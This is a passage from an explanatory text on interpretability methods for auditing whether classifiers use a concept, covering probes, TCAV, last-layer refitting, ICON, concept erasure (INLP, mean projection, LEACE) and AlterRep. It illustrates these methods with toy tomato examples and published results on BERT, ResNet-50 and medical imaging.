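A cue that predicts a condition at every hospital can still be useless for diagnosing untreated patients. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. These tubes are common in X-rays labelled with the condition, so a classifier could learn to look for the tube. It might do well on X-rays from any hospital that treats such patients, but miss the condition in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

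## Does finding a concept inside a network show that the network uses it?

An auditor can easily swap the marker on an X-ray but can't easily change only the patient's age, and many other cues that worry auditors are just as hard to edit. Auditors can instead leave the input unchanged and look for the cue in the network's representations, usually with a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this kind of research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long list of properties that researchers could read from activations. The paper adds that the field still needs to be careful about what it concludes from such findings.

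### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through a finished network and record the representation *r* that one layer computes for each. They then train the probe to predict the property from *r*, without changing the network. For a property that is either present or absent, a linear probe computes

$$p(\text{present} \mid r) = \sigma(w \cdot r + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

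The product *w* · *r* multiplies each activation by its weight and sums the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels.

A probe's high score on new examples may mean that the representation contains the property in an easily readable form, or that the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) separate these explanations in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by adding a control task with random labels. They probed ELMo, an early language network, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar does not predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

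A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its score on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the second.

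Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve one by returning whatever tag the word had in the training data. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on GPT-2, a later language network. When they replaced its trained weights with random ones, a linear probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. So accuracy on a control task also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from its representation. Even without these problems, a control task could only help show that a concept can be read from a network, not that the network uses it.

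### Properties that the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks keep information that is useless for their task. They selected 69,652 MultiNLI training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. They trained networks on these pairs and on an equal number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for the tense of new sentences. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

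Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above chance, and training on varied tenses still made hardly any difference.

They also built a task with no real language in it. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and they inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it in the network's representations well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

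These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task never required, but they don't quite show that the property has no effect on its output. A network trained only on the past tense might respond to the present tense in some arbitrary way, and we could find this out only by changing the tense of its input.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. But failure isn't conclusive either, as the middle layers of the object-counting vision transformers showed.

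### From a probe to a concept vector

A linear probe also gives a direction, *w*. Moving a representation along *w* raises the probe's estimate that the property is present. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use this direction to stand for the concept. For stripes, they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, train a linear probe to separate the two sets at some layer, and scale its *w* to length 1 to get a concept vector, *v*.

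Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), asks whether a small step along *v* would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra". Let *g*(*r*) be the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from the representation *r*. The sensitivity for a photograph *x* is

$$S(x) = \nabla g(r(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient ∇*g* lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive:

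$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_{\text{zebra}} : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_{\text{zebra}}|}$$

Even a meaningless direction gets a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV comes closer to measuring use than a probe does, because its calculation includes the layers that produce the output. Kim and colleagues tested it in a setting where they could determine the answer independently. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and the captions were wrong more often for some networks than for others. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy without captions. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, however reliable the captions were, but for cucumbers they relied on it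 more as the captions got worse. The TCAV scores matched both patterns.

The score depends only on the sign of *S*, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every photograph gets a perfect 1. More seriously, *v* may represent something other than the intended concept.

### Accurate vectors for the wrong feature

A probe is itself a classifier, so it can learn a proxy too. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show this by building concept vectors from pictures that don't contain the concept. They worked with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure is:

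1. Train a standard probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses until it has wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from the original 50 photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on new photographs, half of them with horses.

The second probe's training data contains no horses, but the probe may learn to detect pasture. On average over the 148 objects, the standard probes were right 81% of the time and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The two vectors for each object also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

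Some of this agreement may result from the procedure itself. The first probe's output determines which pictures the second is trained on, so the second tends to respond to the same features as the first, including features that belong to the object. For example, a cow that the first probe misclassifies as a horse still has four legs, as a horse does.

Changing the backgrounds is a more direct test. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues put the objects in front of random backgrounds, the standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Part of that fall may come from the unnatural pictures, but a probe that had found the object itself should have done better. The best of the probes they trained to match the object's outline reached only 61% on the random backgrounds.

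A concept can get a high TCAV score even if the network doesn't use it, because its vector may partly represent another concept that the network does use. Suppose a representation contains one number for cars and one for roads, and the class score depends only on roads, so the gradient is (0, 1). A pure car vector, (1, 0), gives a sensitivity of 0, but a car vector that leans towards roads, (0.8, 0.6), gives 0.6 for every photograph. Because the sensitivity is always positive, the TCAV score is 1, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network uses cars.

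Concept vectors can still have some of the expected effect on a network's output. In the same ResNet-50, a step along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking what a vector responds to before relying on it, instead of trusting the probe's accuracy.

### Refitting the last layer

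The clearest evidence that networks encode more than they use comes from an experiment that changes only the last layer. In a typical image network, this layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations for each class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then replaced the last layer with one fitted on about 500 held-out photographs, with equal numbers of each combination of bird type and background. The new layer is in effect a linear probe for the label, used as the classifier.

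Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so the representation must already have contained the information needed to recognise the birds. The old last layer had given it too little weight compared with the background.

The network did use the bird, but a misleading background could outweigh it. In a related experiment, a network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures reached 93.7%, without refitting, when the same birds were shown on plain grey. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

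The networks also varied more in how much they used the information than in how much of it could be read out. Across eight training settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before refitting, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards.

This doesn't mean that training on Waterbirds taught the network to recognise birds. Like most researchers who use this dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. They also tested what each stage of training contributed:

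| Earlier layers trained on | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without its minority groups | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet only | none | 88.7% |

Most of the readable information about birds evidently came from ImageNet, just as most of the readable information about tense came from pretrained word vectors. But pretraining isn't always the main source. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a proxy for blond hair, the score of a network with no pretraining rose from 39.8% to 85.0% after refitting.

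Refitting the last layer also can't recover what the earlier layers never computed. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image shows a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label every time in training, the network got 0% accuracy on the worst group. Refitting its last layer raised that only to about 61.4%, the accuracy reached by refitting a network trained on digits without vehicles. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, the earlier layers held much more information about the vehicle.

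### Heat maps

Heat maps, like those of the COVID-19 X-rays, don't need a probe, but they can mislead people about which cue matters. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heat maps from two of their caption networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. Their answers identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, which is about chance. People were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

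In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations can reveal a proxy when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks that demonstrably relied on a planted proxy and tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept vectors, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output. None was effective at revealing an unknown proxy, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that a network depended on a proxy when it didn't.

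*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may work for unknown proxies. It judges a method by comparing its explanations for networks with and without the proxy. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but an auditor usually has only one network and so can't make this comparison.

A heat map is probably most useful as a source of suspects to test, as it was for DeGrave and colleagues.

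### Comparing concepts with one another

Probes usually test concepts one at a time, so their scores also depend on how the concepts are correlated in the audit data. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ICON decomposition* with a skin-lesion classifier whose training pictures never contained the artifact they tested, the dark rim of a microscope lens. They inserted the rim into a growing share of the melanoma pictures in the audit data, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network did not change, but a linear probe's score for the rim rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. The score rose because the network's representation responded to melanoma, which now predicted the rim.

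ICON gave the rim less than 1% in the last two layers, whatever the correlation. It takes all the candidate concepts together, along with the correct label, and divides a layer's variance among them. Variance here is the amount by which the activations differ from one example to another. The method has two steps:

1. **Finding shared patterns.** ICON looks for the weighted mix of concepts and the direction in the representation that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pattern from both sides and repeats until a new pattern adds little.
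2. **Dividing the credit.** Within each pattern, it starts with the concept that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones haven't explained.

Suppose sex explains 30% of the variance in a pattern, and income explains 6% by itself, but only because it is correlated with sex. A separate probe for income would still detect income. ICON counts sex first, and income then explains no additional variance. Variance that no concept explains goes into a remainder, so the shares add up to 1. If the remainder is large, the auditor's list of concepts may be incomplete.

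Rane and colleagues applied ICON to two networks that read brain scans. The first distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. According to ICON, the network's output depended mainly on sex, and binge drinking explained almost none of it once sex was accounted for. When they retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller sample may explain some of the fall, but the result fits ICON's finding.

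The second network estimated people's age. A probe ranked sex second among the concepts other than age, but ICON gave sex a share of about zero. Two further checks supported ICON's result. The network's error on a test set with an unusual pattern for sex differed by only 0.002 years from its error on a matched set, and a statistical test found no significant link between sex and the network's estimate after accounting for age and the other top-ranked concepts. So sex could be read from both networks, but only the first seems to have relied on it.

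Like a linear probe, ICON can miss concepts that a network encodes nonlinearly. Its rule for shared variance favours the strongest candidate, which reduces false alarms but could hide a real shortcut. If a proxy almost always occurs with the label in the audit data, ICON may attribute the proxy's effect to the label. An auditor can reduce this risk by using data in which the two are less closely correlated.

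A concept can also account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the network's decision. In Su and Zhang's construction, where the output depends on *Z* but not on *M*, ICON would attribute about half of the representation to *M* but none of the output. This is why Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept from layer to layer. For instance, the microscope rim appeared in the early layers of both a clean network and one trained to depend on it, but it remained near the output only in the second. They describe ICON as observational and advise confirming its findings with targeted tests.

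### When an audit finds a readable cue

An auditor who finds that a probe can recover sex from a medical network has reason to test whether the network uses it, but hasn't yet found a fault. Rejecting every network from which a probe could recover sex would have meant rejecting both the brain-age network and the binge-drinking network. The auditor can test for use by changing the cue and checking whether the output changes, either by editing the input or by altering the representation, for example by removing what the probe finds.

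Probing for the intended concept is also useful. If a classifier fails on waterbirds pictured against land but a probe can still identify the kind of bird, training a new last layer on a few hundred balanced examples may be enough to repair it. If the probe can't, the developers may need different training data or a different network.

A network may later come to use information that it doesn't use today. Refitting the last layer changed how much the Waterbirds network relied on the background, and refitting it on unbalanced data could increase that reliance. An audit therefore applies only to the network as tested, and auditors should repeat it after any further training. Unused information also matters if developers pass the representations to another system, as Ravichander and colleagues note, because that system may use what the original network didn't.

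## What happens when a concept is erased or flipped inside the network?

A linear probe's output depends only on the representation's component along the probe's direction, *w*. Removing that component from every representation makes the probe give the same output for every input. The remaining layers can then run on the edited representations, and any change in the network's output must come from what was removed.

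In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property for a task by removing the property. They reasoned that if the network uses the property, removing it should make the network worse at the task.

### Erasing by repeated projection

Amnesic probing has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations at one layer.
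2. Remove the probe's direction from every representation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction as well, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered representations and measure its performance.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original representations and compare the damage.

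The first three steps are a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced. It repeats the projection because several directions can each carry part of the same property. For a representation *r*, a single projection gives

$$r' = r - \frac{r \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The fraction is the amount of *w* in *r*. Subtracting that amount makes *r*′ · *w* zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same answer.

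The grocer's tomato classifier might represent each tomato with two numbers, redness (positive for red skin, negative for green) and tray colour (positive for blue, negative for white). The network outputs "ripe" if redness is above zero, regardless of tray colour. If the probe for tray colour has learned *w* = (0, 1), erasing that concept changes the representation of a ripe tomato on a blue tray from (1, 2) to (1, 2) − 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). The redness is still 1, so the network still outputs "ripe".

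Now suppose the network adds the two numbers and outputs "ripe" if the sum is above zero. A green tomato on a blue tray, (−1, 2), has a sum of 1, so the network wrongly classifies it as ripe. The projection changes the tomato's values to (−1, 0), and the output becomes "unripe". With an accurate probe, erasure can distinguish a network that uses the tray from one that merely encodes it.

### Readable but not needed

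Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses six grammatical properties to predict words. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object, etc.) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
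| Part of speech, fine classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

How well a probe could detect a property did not predict how much erasing it hurt performance (the rank correlation was about 0.09). Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, yet erasing them did no harm. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to detect, and erasing them did the most damage.

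The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the damage follows the number of directions removed in exact order, from 738 down to 22. BERT's representation has only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whatever the directions mean. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises the rank correlation to about 0.6, but six properties are too few to distinguish that from chance. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because INLP removed few directions and BERT's predictions hardly changed.

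As a further control, Elazar and colleagues attached the property's true value to each erased representation and retrained the output stage. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech and 97.3% for coarse ones, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, INLP removed 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than the representation has. Erasure and random removal then gave the same accuracy, 4.67%.

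Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of rounds needed to erase a concept depends on the coordinates of the representation. They take a representation with two independent numbers, *S* and *N*, and a concept that depends only on the sign of *S*. Erasing the concept takes one round for (*S*, *N*) but two for (*S* + *N*, *N*), although both contain exactly the same information. The number of rounds therefore doesn't show that grammatical relations occupy 738 directions in BERT.

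### Erasers that remove less

INLP needs many rounds partly because of the probe it usually trains, a support vector machine. This kind of probe sets its boundary by the examples nearest to it and ignores most of the others. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replace the trained probe with a simple average. Their mean projection uses

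$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average representations with and without the property. One projection along this *w* gives the two groups the same average. To remove gender from a set of word vectors, mean projection needed one projection and INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP also changed the vectors in other ways, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues could reproduce these changes by adding random projections after their own. The method's weakness is that a few extreme examples can pull an average, and with it *w*, in the wrong direction.

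*LEACE* (2023) justifies targeting averages by proving that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average representation. If these averages match, so do the probe's average outputs, and variation around that shared output cannot reduce the expected error under the usual training losses.

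Many functions make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the representations the least, among functions that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift:

$$r_{\text{LEACE}} = r - W^{+} P\, W (r - \mathbb{E}[r])$$

*W* rescales the representation so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally. *P* keeps only the directions that vary with the concept, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the representation removes the concept and the part of the other numbers that the concept predicts.

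The guarantee covers only linear probes, and only the data used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes of the celebrity photographs in CelebA from four image networks. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The success of the small networks matters for tests of whether a classifier uses a concept, because the layers after an erasure are usually nonlinear too and may recover what a linear probe can't. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, calls nonlinear erasure an open challenge.

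### Amnesic probing again

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the six experiments with all three erasers. BERT's accuracy without erasure was 94.1%.

| Property | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | After random removal | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
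| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Part of speech, fine | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Part of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
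| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its results can't show whether BERT uses them. Mean projection and LEACE passed this control every time. Erasing grammatical relations had seemed to ruin BERT's predictions, but the drop was only 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Coarse parts of speech were the easiest property to read, yet removing them did the least damage, which supports the original finding. But Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data for phrase boundaries, so the evidence for that case, the most striking one, still comes only from INLP.

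The choice of eraser also affects the layer where a property seems to matter most. In *LEACE*'s version of the experiment, which altered one layer of BERT at a time, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most harm at layer 11.

A larger experiment in the same paper erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models. LLaMA 7B's error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older eraser that ignores correlations between activations. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. The model evidently depends on parts of speech, but the older eraser would have made that dependence look much greater. It raised the error above even the 2.90 that a model could get from word frequencies alone.

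### When the probe learns a mixture

All these erasure methods rely on finding a direction specific to the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this often fails when the concept is correlated with the label. A probe for the concept then learns a mixture of the two, and erasure removes some of the information the network legitimately uses to predict the label.

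They prove that this can happen even when the probe could reach perfect accuracy using the concept's own numbers. An example with four tomatoes shows how. The network still uses only redness, and the probe must predict the tray.

| Tomato | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe, blue tray | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Unripe, blue tray | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Ripe, white tray | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
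| Unripe, white tray | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The tray number alone separates blue trays from white ones, so *w* = (0, 1) would be a perfect probe. Its boundary would be at a distance of 1 from the nearest tomatoes, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). But a support vector machine is fitted to have the boundary with the widest gap, and *w* = (1, 1) puts all four tomatoes at a distance of 1.41. The probe it learns therefore mixes tray number with redness, which happens to help separate the two tomatoes nearest the first boundary.

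Projecting along (1, 1) leaves two of the tomatoes with a redness of zero, so the network can no longer classify them. It may also misclassify new tomatoes. A ripe one on a blue tray, (1, 2), becomes (−0.5, 0.5), and the network now calls it "unripe". An equally red one on a white tray, (1, −2), becomes (1.5, −1.5) and stays "ripe". The network's answers now depend on the tray, which it ignored before the erasure. Since the tray is still partly readable, INLP would run a second round, find the direction (−1, 1), and reduce every tomato to (0, 0).

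Kumar and colleagues observed both effects in trained networks. They trained RoBERTa to recognise contradictions in MultiNLI, using only examples with the same value for the negation cue so that the network could not learn to rely on it. Erasing negation should therefore not have affected accuracy, but INLP eventually reduced it to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction that they tried, except zero. In an artificial task, a network had to detect number words, and sentence length was the unwanted concept. Partway through the erasure, when accuracy began to fall, the network's output depended more on length than it had at the start. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that both networks had used the erased concepts.

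Mean projection handles the four tomatoes correctly because each colour of tray holds one ripe and one unripe tomato. The average is (0, 2) on blue trays and (0, −2) on white ones, so the difference contains no redness. But in the grocer's 200 photographs, 90% of the tomatoes on blue trays are ripe and 90% of those on white trays are unripe. If redness and tray are each 1 or −1, the averages are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), so mean projection, too, removes a mixture of redness and tray colour.

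LEACE has this problem too. For these photographs, its formula turns a tomato with redness *a* and tray *b* into (*a* − 0.8*b*, 0). This removes the tray number but also subtracts the part of the redness that the tray predicts. A pale ripe tomato with redness 0.5 ends up at −0.3 on a blue tray and 1.3 on a white one, so its classification now depends on the tray.

The controls in amnesic probing may not detect this. In a large representation, a random direction rarely contains much of the redness, so removing one would do less harm than the erasure. Giving the tray information back would also restore the network's accuracy, because the retrained output stage could add 0.8*b* to the first number and recover the redness exactly. Both results would therefore suggest that the network had used the tray.

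He and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the concept and the label are correlated, and an eraser removes all linear trace of the concept but keeps some linear trace of the label, the concept stays readable among examples with the same label. In the tomato example, after LEACE, every ripe tomato in the photographs has a first number of 0.2 if its tray was blue and 1.8 if it was white.

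The main example from He and colleagues is chest tubes and collapsed lungs. In 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube concept with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. But when they compared only images with the same diagnosis, they could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

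To fix this, they erase the differences within each diagnosis instead of the overall difference. The classifier's AUROC was then 0.865, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as before (0.767). In the tomato example, this version leaves the redness alone and replaces the tray number with 0.8 times the redness, so a network that ignores the tray gives the same answers as before. He and colleagues designed the method to protect patients' privacy when hospitals share representations, but it suits tests of whether a network uses a concept for the same reason. The method needs enough examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis, and only 170 of these X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

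### Flipping instead of erasing

An experimenter can also reverse a property instead of removing it. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, do this with a method called AlterRep, which starts from INLP's probe directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, scaled to length 1. It splits a representation into the part along these directions and the rest, *r*₀, and then computes

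$$r' = r_0 + \alpha \sum_i s_i\, (r \cdot w_i)\, w_i$$

Each *sᵢ* is 1 or −1, whichever makes that probe give the desired answer, and *α* sets the strength. With *w* = (0, 1) and *α* = 1, flipping the tray turns the tomato (1, 2) into its mirror image, (1, −2).

Ravfogel and colleagues used flipping to study sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". To choose "is" over "are", a network has to detect that the verb lies outside the clause "the officers love". They hid the verb, altered BERT's representation of the hidden word as if it were inside the clause, and checked whether "are" became more likely. Probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer, but only flips in the middle layers changed BERT's verb predictions in the way English grammar predicts. To keep information about singular and plural out of the flipped directions, they had trained the probes on past-tense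 sentences, where most verbs have the same form for both.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared flipping a concept with erasing it. They note that earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, had tested only linear erasers. In their test, the network had to choose the right verb form in sentences like "The boy with the keys locks the door". Each method was meant to change how the network represented the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") while preserving how it represented the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They judged each method with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two numbers were uncorrelated.

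**Completeness** measures whether the intervention did what it should to the target property. After a flip, the validation probe should be certain of the new value. After an erasure, it should give each of the *k* possible values the same probability. If *δ* is the distance between the probe's actual and ideal probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences), then

$$C_{\text{flip}} = 1 - \delta, \qquad C_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

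Suppose the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after erasure. The ideal is 0.5, so *δ* is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

**Selectivity** measures whether the other property stayed the same. It is 1 minus the change in that property's probabilities, as a fraction of the largest change possible. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a reliability score, their harmonic mean:

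$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

This is low if either score is low, so a method can't score well by doing nothing, which gives perfect selectivity, or by destroying the representation. The table gives each method's best result in BERT's final layer.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
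| AutoAttack | nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE searches for the smallest set of directions whose removal prevents even the best linear probe from detecting the concept. The nonlinear flips make small changes to the representation until a small neural network predicts the opposite value. These flips were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three layers. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, although BERT normally gets 98.6% of these sentences right.

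AlterRep and INLP used the same probes here, so the large gap between them must come from what each does with the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the goal of erasure. Flipping the number of "boy" should produce a representation that resembles that of the same sentence with "boys", but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were trained on real sentences, so it is unclear what they should output for a representation without number. INLP's low completeness may therefore be partly due to a flaw in the measurement. BERT's own output stage was not trained on such representations either, so it is also unclear what it should output.

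*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only on its medical data for a similar reason. A patient can lack a symptom, but changing someone's gender or occupation means replacing one value with another. Even for symptoms, LEACE gives patients with and without the symptom the same average representation, which isn't the same as representing them all as symptom-free.

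These results answer only part of Kumar and colleagues' objection. AlterRep scores higher because it changes the target more completely, but its selectivity is slightly lower than INLP's. If the direction is wrong, flipping does more harm than erasing. Erasing the mixed direction (1, 1) moved the ripe tomato from (1, 2) to (−0.5, 0.5), while flipping along it gives (−2, −1), which is much further into "unripe". The selectivity scores also cover only one other property.

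### What a drop in accuracy shows

If accuracy falls more after erasing a concept than after removing the same number of random directions, the network was using some information in the erased directions. Showing that this information is the concept itself requires more evidence. The eraser should come from data in which the concept and the label are uncorrelated, or should work within each label. Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing the eraser on a network known not to use the concept, because a sound eraser should not change that network's decisions. The size of the drop is a poor measure of reliance because it varied so much between erasers in BERT and LLaMA.

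If accuracy doesn't fall, the later layers can do the task on those inputs without the concept's linear trace at that layer. The network may still use the concept, because nonlinear traces can survive, and earlier layers may already have used it and passed on the result. Elazar and colleagues give the latter explanation for the phrase boundaries. Another cue may also have taken the concept's place.

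Accuracy can even rise when a network stops using a proxy. Suppose the grocer's network answers "ripe" whenever redness plus twice the tray number is above zero. Each number is either 1 or −1, so the tray decides every answer, and the network is right on 90% of the photographs. Cleanly erasing the tray number leaves only the redness, and accuracy rises to 100%. The answer changes in all 20 photographs where the tray and the ripeness disagree, which shows that the network relied on the tray. Someone who looked only for a drop in accuracy would conclude that it hadn't.

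## Can swapping internal states tell intended reasoning from a heuristic?

An erased representation may not correspond to any real sentence, which makes the network's output hard to interpret. An interchange intervention instead replaces activations with ones from another real input. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and records the source's activations at some location. They then rerun the network on the base with those activations in the same location, and look at the output. Many researchers call this activation patching.

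Swapping internal states requires a more precise hypothesis than erasure does, because the experimenter has to predict the output after every swap. The predictions come from a causal model, a small set of variables and rules that describe how the network might solve the task.

### Two causal models of "not"

Suppose a classifier must decide whether one sentence entails another, and the two sentences differ in a single word. "She owns a dog" entails "She owns an animal", because a dog is a kind of animal, but the reverse doesn't hold. Adding "not" reverses the entailment, so "She does not own an animal" entails "She does not own a dog".

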